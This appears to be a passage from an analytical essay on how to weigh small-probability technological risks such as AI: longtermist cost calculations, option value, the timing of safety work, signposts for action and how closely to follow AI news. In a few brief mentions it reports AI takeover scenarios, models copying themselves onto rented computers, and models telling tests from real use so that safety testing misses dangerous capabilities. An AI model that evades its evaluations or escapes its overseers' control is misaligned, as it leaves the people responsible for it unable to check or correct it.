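The most developed argument from small probabilities is the one for strong longtermism. Greaves and MacAskill define this as the view that, in the most important decisions we face today, the near-best options overall are also near-best for the far future, and do much more good there than in the next hundred years or so. For comparison they use bednets against malaria, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They work with three figures for the expected number of future people, all of which they consider cautious. These are their results for the lives that $100 would save:

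| Use of $100 | 10^24 future people | 10^18 | 10^14 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reducing risks from AI | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |

If there will be 10^14 future people, AI safety is the only intervention in the table estimated to do more good per dollar than bednets, but it also has the weakest evidence. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, while Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard quantitative evidence exists for work on AI safety. They assume that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is at least 0.1%, and that spending $1 billion would remove at least 1% of that risk. Shrinking each estimate more when its evidence is weaker would make the gap between AI and asteroids much smaller than it is in the table.

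Greaves and MacAskill also assume that a benefit doesn't matter less just because it comes later, and that current spending is low. They aren't sure that strong longtermism would still hold if the world already spent 10% of its income on the best long-term projects.

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, accepts expected value reasoning and the importance of future people, but denies that reducing existential risk is astronomically valuable. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. His model comes from Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, and it gives each century the same value v and the same chance r of human extinction. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which is only four centuries' worth if the risk is 20% per century and almost a thousand if it is 0.1%.

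Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving is worth v/r, which is this century plus everything expected after it. Multiplying the two gives

f × r × v/r = f × v.

In this model, halving existential risk is worth half a century, whether the risk is 20% or 2%. When risk is higher, the same proportional cut is more likely to save humanity, but the future it saves is correspondingly shorter, so the two effects cancel out. Higher estimates of existential risk therefore don't strengthen the case for working on it, although people who give alarming figures usually think they do.

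Thorstad also tries more generous assumptions. If the value of each century rises linearly, a 10% cut in a 20% risk is still worth only half as much as the present century. Lowering the risk by 10% in every century from now on would be worth only five-ninths of a century.

Thorstad's model removes the trillions of future lives from the calculation and values a reduction in existential risk at only a fraction of a century, but AI safety can still be a good use of money. Suppose a century is worth ten billion lives and AI makes up half of all existential risk. Greaves and MacAskill's $1 billion would then cut the total risk by 0.5%, which is worth 50 million lives, or $20 per life. If the total risk is 20% and AI contributes only their cautious 0.1 percentage points, the cost is about $2,000 per life, still half the cost of saving a life with bednets. These results depend mostly on the guess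 that $1 billion would prevent 1% of AI catastrophes.

The assumption that would bring the trillions back is what Thorstad, following the astronomer Carl Sagan, calls the time of perils: risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the paper, includes figures for a 10% cut in this century's risk when the risk is 20% per century during the perils. In centuries of present value, the cut is worth:

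| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The time of perils has to be short, and the risk after it has to be very low. Thorstad doubts both. Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would grow wiser, but Thorstad finds few details about how this would reduce risk so much. Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that richer societies will spend more on safety. Thorstad answers that new technology causes most of the risk, and that safety technology can itself be dangerous. For example, a country that can deflect asteroids from the Earth could also steer one towards it.

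Thorstad leaves out the most relevant argument here for the time of perils. Advanced AI might end the perils by putting civilisation under the control of a single system able to manage the other risks. Greaves and MacAskill think an AI that gained control could keep it for as long as civilisation lasts, whether its goals were good or bad. If they are right, what happens with AI could settle the level of risk for a very long time, and Thorstad's assumption of constant risk fails. Someone who expects AI to be more like electricity doesn't have this reason to reject the assumption.

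### The charge of false precision

In the AlgorithmWatch position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) object to this kind of calculation altogether. They say that expected utility theory ideally uses objective probabilities, such as how often a coin lands heads, whereas probabilities for human-level AI come from polling experts about something that has never happened. Multiplying even a 1% chance by virtually endless future generations then makes every present concern look unimportant, including respect for human rights. They also suspect that the method favours dangers that are easy to model. Human rights violations could weaken democracy, which could leave countries unable to cooperate against a threat to civilisation. Loi and colleagues consider this about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI, and say that longtermists give it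 far less attention.

The point about objective probabilities applies equally to ignoring the technology. Nobody can run repeated trials of an unprecedented technology, so a minister who decides to ignore it is also relying on a judgement about how likely it is to matter. Writing the judgement down at least lets other people dispute it. Greaves and MacAskill also examine how low the numbers would have to be for the conclusion to fail. If there were 10^14 future people, a 0.001% chance of an AI catastrophe, and $1 billion prevented only 0.001% of such catastrophes, $100 spent on AI safety would save 0.001 lives, fewer than the same amount spent on bednets. They call this combination of figures unreasonable but admit that the issue is contentious.

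That figure of 0.001 lives is a million billion times smaller than the highest one in their table, for the same $100. Some decision theorists would respond by using a range of probabilities instead of a single one, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists imprecise probabilities among four major challenges to expected utility theory. If part of a reasonable range favours bednets and part favours AI safety, the calculation can't rank them, and the charge of false precision is fair. That charge is weaker against cost-benefit arguments that ignore future generations, because these don't multiply anything by trillions of people.

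The objection about neglected causes is easier to answer. The same calculation can include the probability that human rights violations lead, through a chain of events, to the collapse of civilisation. Loi and colleagues themselves say that the supposed bias needs empirical research, and MacAskill and Moorhouse, whom they criticise, already list AI-enabled autocracies among the main challenges.

The objection about rights would remain even if the estimates were more accurate. If some rights can't be traded for other benefits, expected value is the wrong tool for deciding whether to violate them. Greaves and MacAskill allow for this and apply their argument mainly to choices such as which charity to fund, where they see no serious conflict with anyone's rights. A government has duties that a donor doesn't. It can move research money towards preventing a catastrophe that may never happen, but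 it still has to protect a person whom an algorithm has wrongly refused a benefit.

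## Whether to study a technology early or wait

Someone who agrees that a 5% chance deserves attention still has to decide what kind of attention to give it, and when. The ministry could start preparing for the technology now, pay for a study first and prepare only if the results are worrying, or wait and see what happens.

### What a study is worth

The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before having to decide. Suppose the technology has a 5% chance of arriving and would cause a loss of 150 units if it did. Preparing costs 10 units and prevents the whole loss. Without a study, preparing saves 7.5 units on average (5% of 150), which is 2.5 less than it costs, so the ministry should not prepare.

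A perfect study would reveal whether the technology is coming. The ministry would then prepare only in the 5% of cases where it needed to, and gain 140 units each time, so the study is worth 7.0 units before subtracting its own cost. With a less reliable study, the ministry misses some arrivals and prepares for others that never happen:

| How often the study is right | Expected gain from justified warnings | Expected cost of false alarms | Value of the study |
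| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always | 7.0 | 0 | 7.0 |
| 80% of the time | 5.6 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| 60% of the time | 4.2 | 3.8 | 0.4 |

A warning from the 80% study raises the chance of arrival from 5% to about 17%. A warning from the 60% study raises it only to 7.3%, just above the 6.7% at which preparation breaks even. A study that is right less than about 58% of the time is worth nothing, because no result from it could justify preparing. Studying a technology early can therefore be worthwhile even when it is too soon to prepare for it, but only if the early evidence is accurate enough.

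The value of information doesn't rise in step with expected impact. If the loss were 15,000 units instead of 150, the expected impact would be a hundred times as large, but a perfect study would be worth 9.5 units instead of 7.0. The ministry ought to prepare for a loss of that size anyway, so the study could only save it 10 units in the 95% of cases where the technology never arrives. Studying whether a technology will arrive pays most when the decision to prepare is close. (A study can also show how to prepare, and that part of its value does grow with the stakes.)

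### Irreversible choices

Waiting can provide information too, and that information matters most when one of the choices is permanent. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out its value in 1974. Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) explains the idea with land that people can develop now or later but cannot restore afterwards.

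To add some made-up numbers, suppose that preserved land will be worth 50 next period, and developed land either 100 or 10 with equal probability. Developed land is worth 55 on average, so an owner who had to settle the matter today would develop. An owner who waits can develop if the value turns out to be 100 and preserve if it turns out to be 10, which is worth (100 + 50) ÷ 2 = 75. The difference of 20 is the option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. In general,

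option value = E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P]),

where D and P are next period's values of developed and preserved land, and E is the average over the possible outcomes. Option value is never negative, but the owner should still wait only if developing now would earn less than an extra 20 in the meantime.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same idea to business investment, such as building a factory when next year's prices are unknown. Fisher showed that the two versions are mathematically equivalent. In both, waiting has option value only if the decision-maker expects to learn something, so it has none for a ministry that does not expect to.

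People often use this argument to favour delaying a dangerous technology, because nobody can recall it once it has spread. But money spent on precautions may be just as hard to recover, which is a reason to delay them too. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) gives the example of a pollution policy with an unrecoverable cost of $2 billion. The policy would prevent $2.5 billion of damage on average, so a standard cost-benefit analysis favours adopting it now. But in ten years people will know whether the pollution does $30 of damage per ton each year or only $10. Waiting is better by $87 million, because there is an even chance of never having to pay for the policy. If the pollution clears at 1% a year instead of 2%, the damage lasts longer, and acting now is better by $162 million.

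Greater uncertainty favours waiting in Pindyck's model. Widening the possible later damage to either $0 or $40 a ton leaves the average unchanged but raises the advantage of waiting from $87 million to $506 million. Although the worst case is now worse, society adopts the policy in that case anyway, ten years late, so the extra uncertainty matters only through the money saved if the damage is $0. The model also assumes that the higher damage starts only when people find out about it. That assumption doesn't fit a technology whose worst effects could arrive as a surprise, so waiting for news about it is more dangerous.

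Delay also helps less if people learn about a technology mainly by using it. Gans's *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* finds that such learning generally favours faster adoption of AI, because it reveals harms sooner. Economic Policy's summary of the research, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, adds that this depends on being able to reverse the rollout or repair the harm afterwards. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) finds that adoption should be gradual while society learns about the risks, and typically slow at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster productivity growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

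In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for learning both by using a technology and by waiting. They recommend that a regulator cap how much a firm can scale up the technology in each period and adjust the cap as evidence comes in. They prove that this gives the best worst-case guarantee when the regulator doesn't know exactly what the firm knows or wants. The proof assumes that the regulator can enforce the cap, which would be difficult if firms in several countries were racing each other.

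Small trials are another compromise. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) compares three choices for a company: deploying AI fully, running a pilot or waiting. He finds that the pilot beats waiting only if what the company learns is worth more than the pilot costs.

### Two dilemmas about control

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) described a problem now known as the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easy to control early in its development, but people don't yet know enough about its effects to see what needs controlling. By the time they know, the technology is so embedded in daily life that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, a city could have restricted cars quite easily in 1905, but few people then foresaw smog or sprawling suburbs. By 1960 the problems were obvious, but many residents couldn't get to work without a car.

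Collingridge recommended favouring decisions that people can easily correct later, which is much the same as preserving option value. This works better for something like a bus trial, which a city can stop after a year, than for a weapon, because people can't be made to forget how to build it.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar "evidence dilemma". AI is improving quickly, while evidence about its risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. If policymakers act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society vulnerable to serious harm. An earlier version, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes, warned that early measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary". The newer wording makes the risk of acting early look more serious, because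 a useless rule does more harm if nobody can remove it.

Waiting doesn't guarantee better evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so tests before release could miss dangerous capabilities. If models get better at this, a policymaker who waits two years could know less about some risks than they do now.

### Which work to do early

The best time to start also depends on the type of work. Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), discusses five factors:

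| Factor | Why timing matters | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nearsightedness | Distant problems are hard to see clearly | Leave most research on specific risks until later |
| Course setting | A change of direction helps for longer if it comes sooner | Find out early which problems matter most |
| Self-improvement | Skills and efficient organisations keep paying off | Train people and fix organisations early |
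| Growth | Money and supporters can bring in more of both | Invest, raise funds and recruit early |
| Serial depth | Some stages can't start until others finish | Start long research programmes in time |

The main reason to wait is that the distant future is hard to predict. Someone who spends ten years on the safety of one kind of AI may learn that another kind mattered more, or that other researchers would have done the same work anyway. Pandemic planning in the UK had a similar problem, because planners correctly foresaw a pandemic but prepared for the wrong kind. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't allow for people spreading a disease without symptoms, as they did with COVID-19.

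Money, trained people and political influence are less likely to be wasted on the wrong problem, because they can be moved to whatever turns out to matter. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while work on growing the effort or setting its direction was worth ten times as much if done early. He also suggested that an early hour of recruiting could produce a hundred hours of later work. These are guesses. He was least sure about serial depth, the need to start early because some steps must follow others, since examples from business suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most.

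Ord made an exception for early research that shows whether a risk is credible or which parts of it to focus on. A study of this kind was worth 7.0 units to the ministry. A field may also need some specific research early to gain academic credibility, since recruiting is hard when all of its research is abstract.

Ord gave this advice in 2014, when surveys put an even chance of roughly human-level AI by around 2040 or 2050. He proposed emphasising growth and direction for about a decade, then doing more work on specific risks. That decade has passed, so his own argument now favours more specific work than it did then.

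### Preparing for an early arrival

Ord's factors mostly favour leaving direct work until later, but waiting is a mistake if the technology arrives before anyone has done the work. Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that safety researchers should give early arrival more weight than its probability suggests. If AI comes soon, only people already working on safety can help. Each of them then does more good than if AI comes late, because returns diminish as more work is done and many people would have decades to contribute.

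Cotton-Barratt defined "soon" as within twenty years and "later" as the fifty years after that, and collected rough estimates from colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute. The median estimates were that AI was 0.22 times as likely to come soon as later, that present work suited the early scenario 1.5 times as well, and that the later scenario would receive ten times as much work in total. With logarithmic returns, the relative value of extra work on the early scenario is

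0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3.

So work on the early scenario was about three times as valuable, even though that scenario was much less likely. But estimates of the third figure ranged from 1.4 to 30, so the early work could be anywhere from about half as valuable to about 9.9 times as valuable.

This calculation assumes that work done now doesn't affect how much others do later. In a second model, present work attracts more work in proportion, so the comparison depends on how much work each scenario has already received. The median estimate was that the later scenario had received three times as much, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 and makes work on it about one and a half times as valuable as work on early arrival. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models. He concluded that work on neither scenario was so much more valuable that people should ignore the other, and leaned weakly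 towards more work on early arrival.

He also suspected that people avoid such work because they hate looking silly. If an event with a 1% chance doesn't occur, it will usually seem obvious afterwards that it was never going to happen, and anyone who spent twenty years preparing for it will seem to have wasted them.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues against always favouring the early scenario. It compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045. A later date gives people more time to raise money, train researchers and work out what to do. The effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year in the past, and eight more years at that rate would multiply its resources two to six times. The paper also estimates that a future without an AI takeover is worth 30–50% more if automation comes in 2035 instead of 2027,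 so preventing a takeover would achieve more in the 2035 world.

Forethought concludes that the best year to plan for depends on who is planning. Experienced researchers who can start at once probably do most to prevent an AI takeover by planning for 2027, while funders do better to plan for 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well quickly. Forethought thinks people trying to improve a future in which AI doesn't take over should look more than ten years ahead. It calls this a rough research note, and its estimates of the future's value depend on contestable judgements, including about China's influence. The distinction between researchers and funders seems more reliable.

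### Was it too early?

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. On this view, a problem can be real in principle but so distant that working on it is a waste of time.

The economist Robin Hanson has made a more careful case for waiting. He expected human-level AI to be a long way off and to emerge gradually, and thought people would deal with its problems much better once they could see what the systems looked like. He also expected savings to grow in the meantime. He was happy for a few people to think about the subject early. He accepted that far more early work would make sense if a single system might suddenly become far more powerful than all the others, but he considered this unlikely.

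Ng's comparison with Mars has aged badly. Nobody has moved to Mars yet, but Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) also cites a large survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey one year before.

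Hanson's argument has held up better in some respects. He was probably wrong about how far off powerful AI was, but right that people would learn a lot by waiting. Much of today's safety research consists of tests on working models, which nobody could have run in 2015. Progress has also come through many models from competing companies rather than in one sudden jump. But people who wait for better information still need trained staff to use it, and training takes years. Some of the people who now run those tests joined the field early, so it is hard to know how much worse off it would be if everyone had followed Hanson's advice.

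### Preparation that can't wait

The case for waiting is weaker when preparation takes few resources, and MacAskill and Moorhouse say much of it does. If preparing took 5 units of resources instead of 10, the ministry would gain 2.5 units on average by preparing at once.

Some choices also disappear if people wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China agreeing that whichever first develops superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. While neither knows who will win, both should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resulting power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. Once one has won, it has little reason to sign.

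Early rules can also last a long time. The last major international agreement on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements by about 2027. They are willing to leave other problems, such as nanotechnology, until later, because they expect nanotechnology to arrive only after AI can help manage it.

Their argument is strongest for cheap measures that would be useful in many different futures. But even these take some of the minister's time, and people could propose equally cheap precautions for dozens of other technologies.

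### Plans tied to signposts

A ministry that doesn't want to prepare fully now can decide in advance what would make it start. With the earlier figures, it should prepare once the chance of arrival passes 6.7%. People can easily disagree about probabilities, so a practical plan uses signposts, meaning observable events. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest the point when AI has automated half the labour of machine learning researchers. Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing plans when AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help. AI already often finishes day-long software tasks, so that signpost may be close.

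Agreeing on a signpost beforehand helps because gradual change rarely produces an obvious moment to act. Sarma and colleagues also recommend matching the evidence to the decision. Help for displaced workers can follow observed changes in the labour market, while safety measures have to respond to what AI can do before harm appears.

Mengesha and colleagues apply this kind of planning to governments. AI companies have made conditional safety commitments, known as "if-then commitments", but these do not specify what the state should do. The team therefore started from possible crises and considered what a government would need in each, such as the power to shut down a model that has copied itself onto rented computers. To avoid planning only for the most likely crisis, they chose scenarios that differ in specified ways, such as whether anyone intended the harm. They then judged whether each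 government capability would help, whether officials could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it.

The pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, and the team supplied the ratings themselves, at most two per capability. They judged that 12 of the 13 would usually need advance preparation. Coordination within government and between countries ranked highest under most of the decision rules they tried, which suggests that a government could start there before deciding how likely each crisis is. Naming a lead agency for each type of crisis, for example, would cost very little.

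The paper identifies what governments should be able to do, but not which events should trigger the spending. Companies' published thresholds differ, outsiders can't reliably check whether a model has crossed one, and competition pushes companies to continue even if it has. A government could make its own plan more credible by naming the official who decides whether a signpost has appeared and setting aside the money beforehand. It would also have to decide how often to check.

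A signpost is useful only if it appears early enough. The same condition determines when to replace encryption that quantum computers might break. Suppose the ministry's signpost never gives a false alarm but comes in time in only half the cases where the technology arrives. The plan is then worth 3.5 units instead of 7.0. If the ministry could ensure that the signpost always came in time by spending 1 unit now on the slowest part of the preparation, such as training specialists, the plan would be worth 6.0.

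## How closely to watch, and what watching costs

A signpost can trigger a plan only if somebody notices it, and noticing takes time. The time spent monitoring is easy to underestimate because each article or meeting takes so little of it. Half an hour a day comes to about 180 hours a year, more than a month of full-time work. Like a study, monitoring is worth the time only if it changes a decision.

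### Rational inattention

In 2003, the economist Christopher Sims proposed a theory, now called rational inattention, of how people ration attention. As Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021) explain in *Rational Inattention*, it assumes that people can find out whatever they like, but that taking it in takes effort. They choose what to learn and how precisely, and stop when more precision would take more effort than it is worth.

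Suppose a translator is deciding how much to retrain. The right amount depends on what share of translation work AI will take over in the next three years, and the translator's first guess at this has variance σ². An error costs w times its square, so an error twice as large does four times the harm. Reading about the subject reduces the variance to v. The theory measures the information gained as ½ ln(σ²/v), and each unit of it costs λ, so the total expected cost is

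wv + (λ/2) ln(σ²/v).

This is lowest when v = λ/(2w). If σ² is already below that, the translator shouldn't look at all, because even the first piece of information isn't worth the attention it takes.

To put made-up numbers on this, let the first guess have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points (so σ² is 400), and let λ be 200 hours:

| Stakes, w (hours per squared point) | Remaining standard deviation | Information gained | Time spent |
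| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 or less | 20 points | None | None |
| 1 | 10 points | 1 bit | 139 hours |
| 4 | 5 points | 2 bits | 277 hours |
| 100 | 1 point | 4.3 bits | 599 hours |

A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Once the translator is paying any attention, quadrupling the stakes adds exactly one bit, however high the stakes already are. From the second row to the last, the stakes rise a hundredfold, but the time spent rises only a little over fourfold. Each bit removes three quarters of the remaining variance, so there is soon little left to learn. For this kind of attention, following the expected-impact rule would mean spending far too much time when the stakes are high.

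The stakes in the formula are those of the person's own decision, which may have little to do with how much the technology matters to the world. Maćkowiak and colleagues point out that people pay little attention to political facts when their personal stakes are low. A voter who expects AI to transform the economy, but has one vote in fifty million and no plans to change jobs, could reasonably fall in the top row of the table. This may be sensible for each voter but bad for the country.

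What people need to learn also depends on the decision. Maćkowiak and colleagues describe an employer who has to accept or reject a job applicant. The employer needs to know whether the applicant is better than the alternative, and would waste effort by finding out how much better. Similarly, the ministry that should prepare once the chance of arrival passes 6.7% needs to know whether the chance is above that threshold. Whether it is 20% or 40% makes no difference to that decision, though it might matter for deciding how much to prepare.

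The theory is a less reliable guide to new technologies than to routine choices. Maćkowiak and colleagues think it best fits repeated decisions, such as those of a personnel manager who reads hundreds of CVs a day and has learnt which lines to look at. A driver heading towards a car that has spun out of control has had no such practice. People with mistaken beliefs also attend to the wrong things, which makes their mistakes more harmful. A translator who is certain that machines will never handle idioms has a very small σ², and so, by the formula, has no reason to check.

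### Experiments on attention

Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, showed students a screen of 100 red and blue balls and asked them, in effect, whether 49 or 51 were red. The students had no time limit, so any of them could have counted. In one experiment, 52 students answered repeatedly for rewards from 5 to 95 points, with each point adding one percentage point to the chance of winning $40. Accuracy rose from 67% at the lowest reward to only 75% at the highest.

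The general theory did well, since 81% of these students gave answers consistent with weighing accuracy against some cost of effort. The version with the logarithmic cost did worse. Fitted to the 67% figure, it predicts hardly any mistakes at 95 points. Averaging over students who find the task easy and those who find it hard exaggerates the gap between predicted and actual accuracy, but the gap also appeared within individuals. In 221 comparisons of the same student at two reward levels, accuracy rose significantly less than predicted 66 times and significantly more 8 times.

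Another of their experiments, with 28 students, is more relevant to monitoring. One option paid a safe 50 points, and a second paid slightly more in one case and less in the other. When the second option paid more, students chose it only 28% of the time, presumably because finding out wasn't worth the trouble. Dean and Neligh then added a third option that paid 100 points in one case and nothing in the other. This made it worth counting the balls, and students who had counted noticed when the second option was best. They chose it 56% of the time. New information is therefore worth more to people who have more options, and someone who can't change jobs, move money or influence a policy has less reason to follow the news about AI.

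Higher stakes don't necessarily make people think better. Enke, Gneezy and their co-authors gave 1,236 college students in Nairobi problems designed to exploit faulty intuitions, and raised the usual laboratory payment a hundredfold, to more than a month's income. The students took 40% longer to answer, but their performance improved very slightly or not at all. The result may not carry over from such problems to reading the news, but it is a reason not to judge how well someone understands a subject by the hours they spend on it.

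Outside the laboratory, the best evidence concerns inflation. *The Inflation Attention Threshold and Inflation Surges* (Pfäuti, 2024) estimated that the public's attention to inflation doubles once the rate passes about 4%. *Inflation and attention thresholds* (Korenok, Munro and Chen) measured attention by internet searches and Twitter mentions, and found thresholds in most of the 37 countries studied. *Tell Me Something I Don't Already Know* (Weber, Candia and colleagues, 2025) reported randomised trials in several countries that gave households and firms information about inflation. As inflation rose, the information changed their views less, because they had already been paying attention.

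This is roughly what the theory predicts, and it works fairly well for inflation because people see prices whenever they shop. A technology may give no such signal until its effects are large. Maćkowiak and colleagues say rational inattention also explains why individuals and governments prepare too little for rare events such as pandemics and financial crises.

### How often to check

The translator had to learn about a subject once. If the subject keeps changing, that knowledge goes out of date, and the translator has to decide how often to check the subject again.

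Let each check cost c, let relevant changes come at random at a rate of r per year, and let each year of delay in responding to one cost L. Someone who checks every T years spends c/T a year on checking. A change waits half an interval on average before they notice it, so delay costs them rLT/2 a year. The total is

c/T + rLT/2,

and setting its derivative to zero gives the best interval:

T = √(2c/(rL)).

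Suppose a check takes someone 1 hour, two relevant changes happen each year, and each change wastes 3 hours a week, or 156 hours a year, until the person responds to it. For example, they might be doing by hand something that a new tool does well. The best interval between checks is √(2/312), or 0.08 years (about 29 days). Checking then takes 12.5 hours a year, and delay wastes another 12.5 hours.

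If the stakes quadruple, so that delay wastes 624 hours a year, the interval between checks halves to about 15 days and the time spent checking doubles. An adviser on AI policy who loses a hundred times as much from hearing late should check ten times as often, or about every three days. Attention therefore rises with the square root of the stakes, faster than in Sims's theory but much more slowly than under the expected-impact rule.

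Nobody knows their own r and L very precisely, but rough estimates are enough. Checking twice as often as the rule recommends, or half as often, raises the total time lost to checking and delay by only 25%. But if the same person checked thirty times as often as recommended, at an hour a day, they would spend 365 hours a year to avoid about 12 hours of delay.

The rule assumes that the loss from delay grows steadily, but some opportunities close on a set date. If retraining grants close three weeks after they are announced, the person would miss more than a quarter of them by checking every 29 days, so the interval should be based on the deadline. The rule also assumes that a check always reveals a change that has happened, but if a technology is developed in secret, even daily checks of public sources may find nothing.

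### Following AI

AI is changing quickly, which raises r and favours frequent checks. But there is also a lot of trivial news about it, which raises c. Someone who skims 20 AI headlines a day at ten seconds each, and finds two a year that matter, spends about ten hours for each useful one. If AI brings four times as many relevant changes as another subject, but each check takes four times as long because of the clutter, the two effects cancel and the best interval stays at 29 days. The total yearly loss still quadruples, from 25 hours to 100, so anything that filters the news is worth much more for AI than for a quieter subject.

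Here are three habits for the person in the example. Reading the feed takes 10 minutes a day, and reading the digest takes an hour a month. The third habit is to read ten alerts a year about events the person has chosen in advance, at 15 minutes each, plus an hour of general reading every quarter. The alerts catch 80% of relevant changes, with an average delay of a week.

| Habit | Hours spent watching per year | Hours lost to delay | Total |
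| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daily feed | 61 | 0.4 | 61 |
| Monthly digest | 12 | 13 | 25 |
| Alerts and a quarterly check | 6.5 | 12.6 | 19 |

The daily feed delivers everything first, but it is the worst of the three except for people whose work depends on responding within days, such as journalists or officials who handle security incidents. A monthly digest has another advantage, because by the end of the month other people have corrected some of the false reports and forgotten most of the unimportant ones.

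Alerts do slightly better, but only if they catch more than about six in ten of the relevant changes. They work for events the person can name beforehand. The translator might ask a colleague to get in touch if a major client starts sending out machine translations for checking, or if a professional association changes its advice on rates. The quarterly check is for changes that nobody thought to name, and a technology as new as AI will bring some.

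In *Advice for Living in A World Being Changed by AI*, Spencer Greenberg, founder of the website Clearer Thinking, recommends choosing a few reliable sources that don't publish too much and skipping other AI news, which is close to the digest approach. Greenberg thinks reading more than a certain amount of this news can be worse than a waste of time. But he also warns against checking too rarely. Some people who dismiss AI have used only free versions, or haven't tried it for over a year, so they are judging systems far weaker than the current ones. An hour of trying a current model on one's own work may correct this better than an hour of reading about AI.

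For careers, Greenberg suggests asking what one's field would look like if everybody in it adopted today's AI, and then what another 18 months of similar progress would change. The answers also help with monitoring, because they show which news would matter. Someone about to choose a degree or change profession has much more to lose from old information, and should check more often until they have decided. Afterwards they can return to the digest.

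### News fatigue

The hours in the table leave out the effect of news on mood, which seems considerable. According to the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2025 Digital News Report* (2025), 40% of people sometimes or often avoid the news, up from 29% in 2017. The survey covered about 97,000 internet users in 48 countries (Lusa, 2025). Among those who avoid the news, 39% said it harms their mood and 31% said the amount exhausts them. In the previous year's survey, 39% of all respondents felt worn out by the amount of news, up from 28% in 2019 (Press Gazette, *News avoidance at record levels as four in ten worn out*).

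The share of people who say they avoid the news was 42% in 2026, which the report's lead author called basically unchanged in the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026). The host added that avoidance is "as much an attitude as it is a behaviour", so some people who say they avoid the news may still follow plenty of it. The figures also cover news in general, including wars and elections, so they don't measure how tired people are of AI in particular.

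The Reuters Institute distinguishes people who consistently avoid news, and typically have little interest in it, from those who avoid it at certain times or on certain topics because there is too much of it. Selective avoiders may be rationing their attention sensibly, but consistent avoiders would probably miss an important change until it affected them. People under 35 are much more likely than older people to say that news is too hard to follow, and clearer explanations would help them more than shorter ones.

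c should include distress as well as reading time. If an hour of AI news leaves someone too anxious to work for another hour, each check takes up 2 hours and the best interval between checks rises from 29 days to 41. Someone who ignores this and reads every day may eventually stop following the subject.

### Relying on specialists

Most people can leave most of the watching to someone else. Suppose 1,000 translators each lose a total of 25 hours a year by following AI for themselves. If a specialist sifts the news for all of them and cuts each check from an hour to ten minutes, each translator should check every 12 days, and the total loss falls to about 10 hours each. Together they save nearly 15,000 hours a year, equivalent to more than eight full-time jobs, while the specialist's work takes only one.

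Some information doesn't exist until a specialist produces it. Maćkowiak and colleagues repeat Sims's example of a prospector who wants to know whether there is oil underground, which somebody can find out only by drilling a test well. Finding out whether a new AI model can help a novice make a weapon also requires a test, which takes experts, computers and sometimes access to the model before its release. Independent evaluators and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute do this kind of testing. Once they have published a result, it costs no more for a million people to use it than for one. Journalists then bring the results to people who wouldn't read a technical report.

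The same feature makes specialists hard to fund. Each translator gains 15 hours a year from the digest, but would gain just as much if the others paid for it. The Reuters Institute found that only 18% of people in 20 richer countries pay for any online news, and most of the rest are happy with what they can get free. Taxes can fund government institutes, and a charity or professional association can fund specialists who serve a smaller group.

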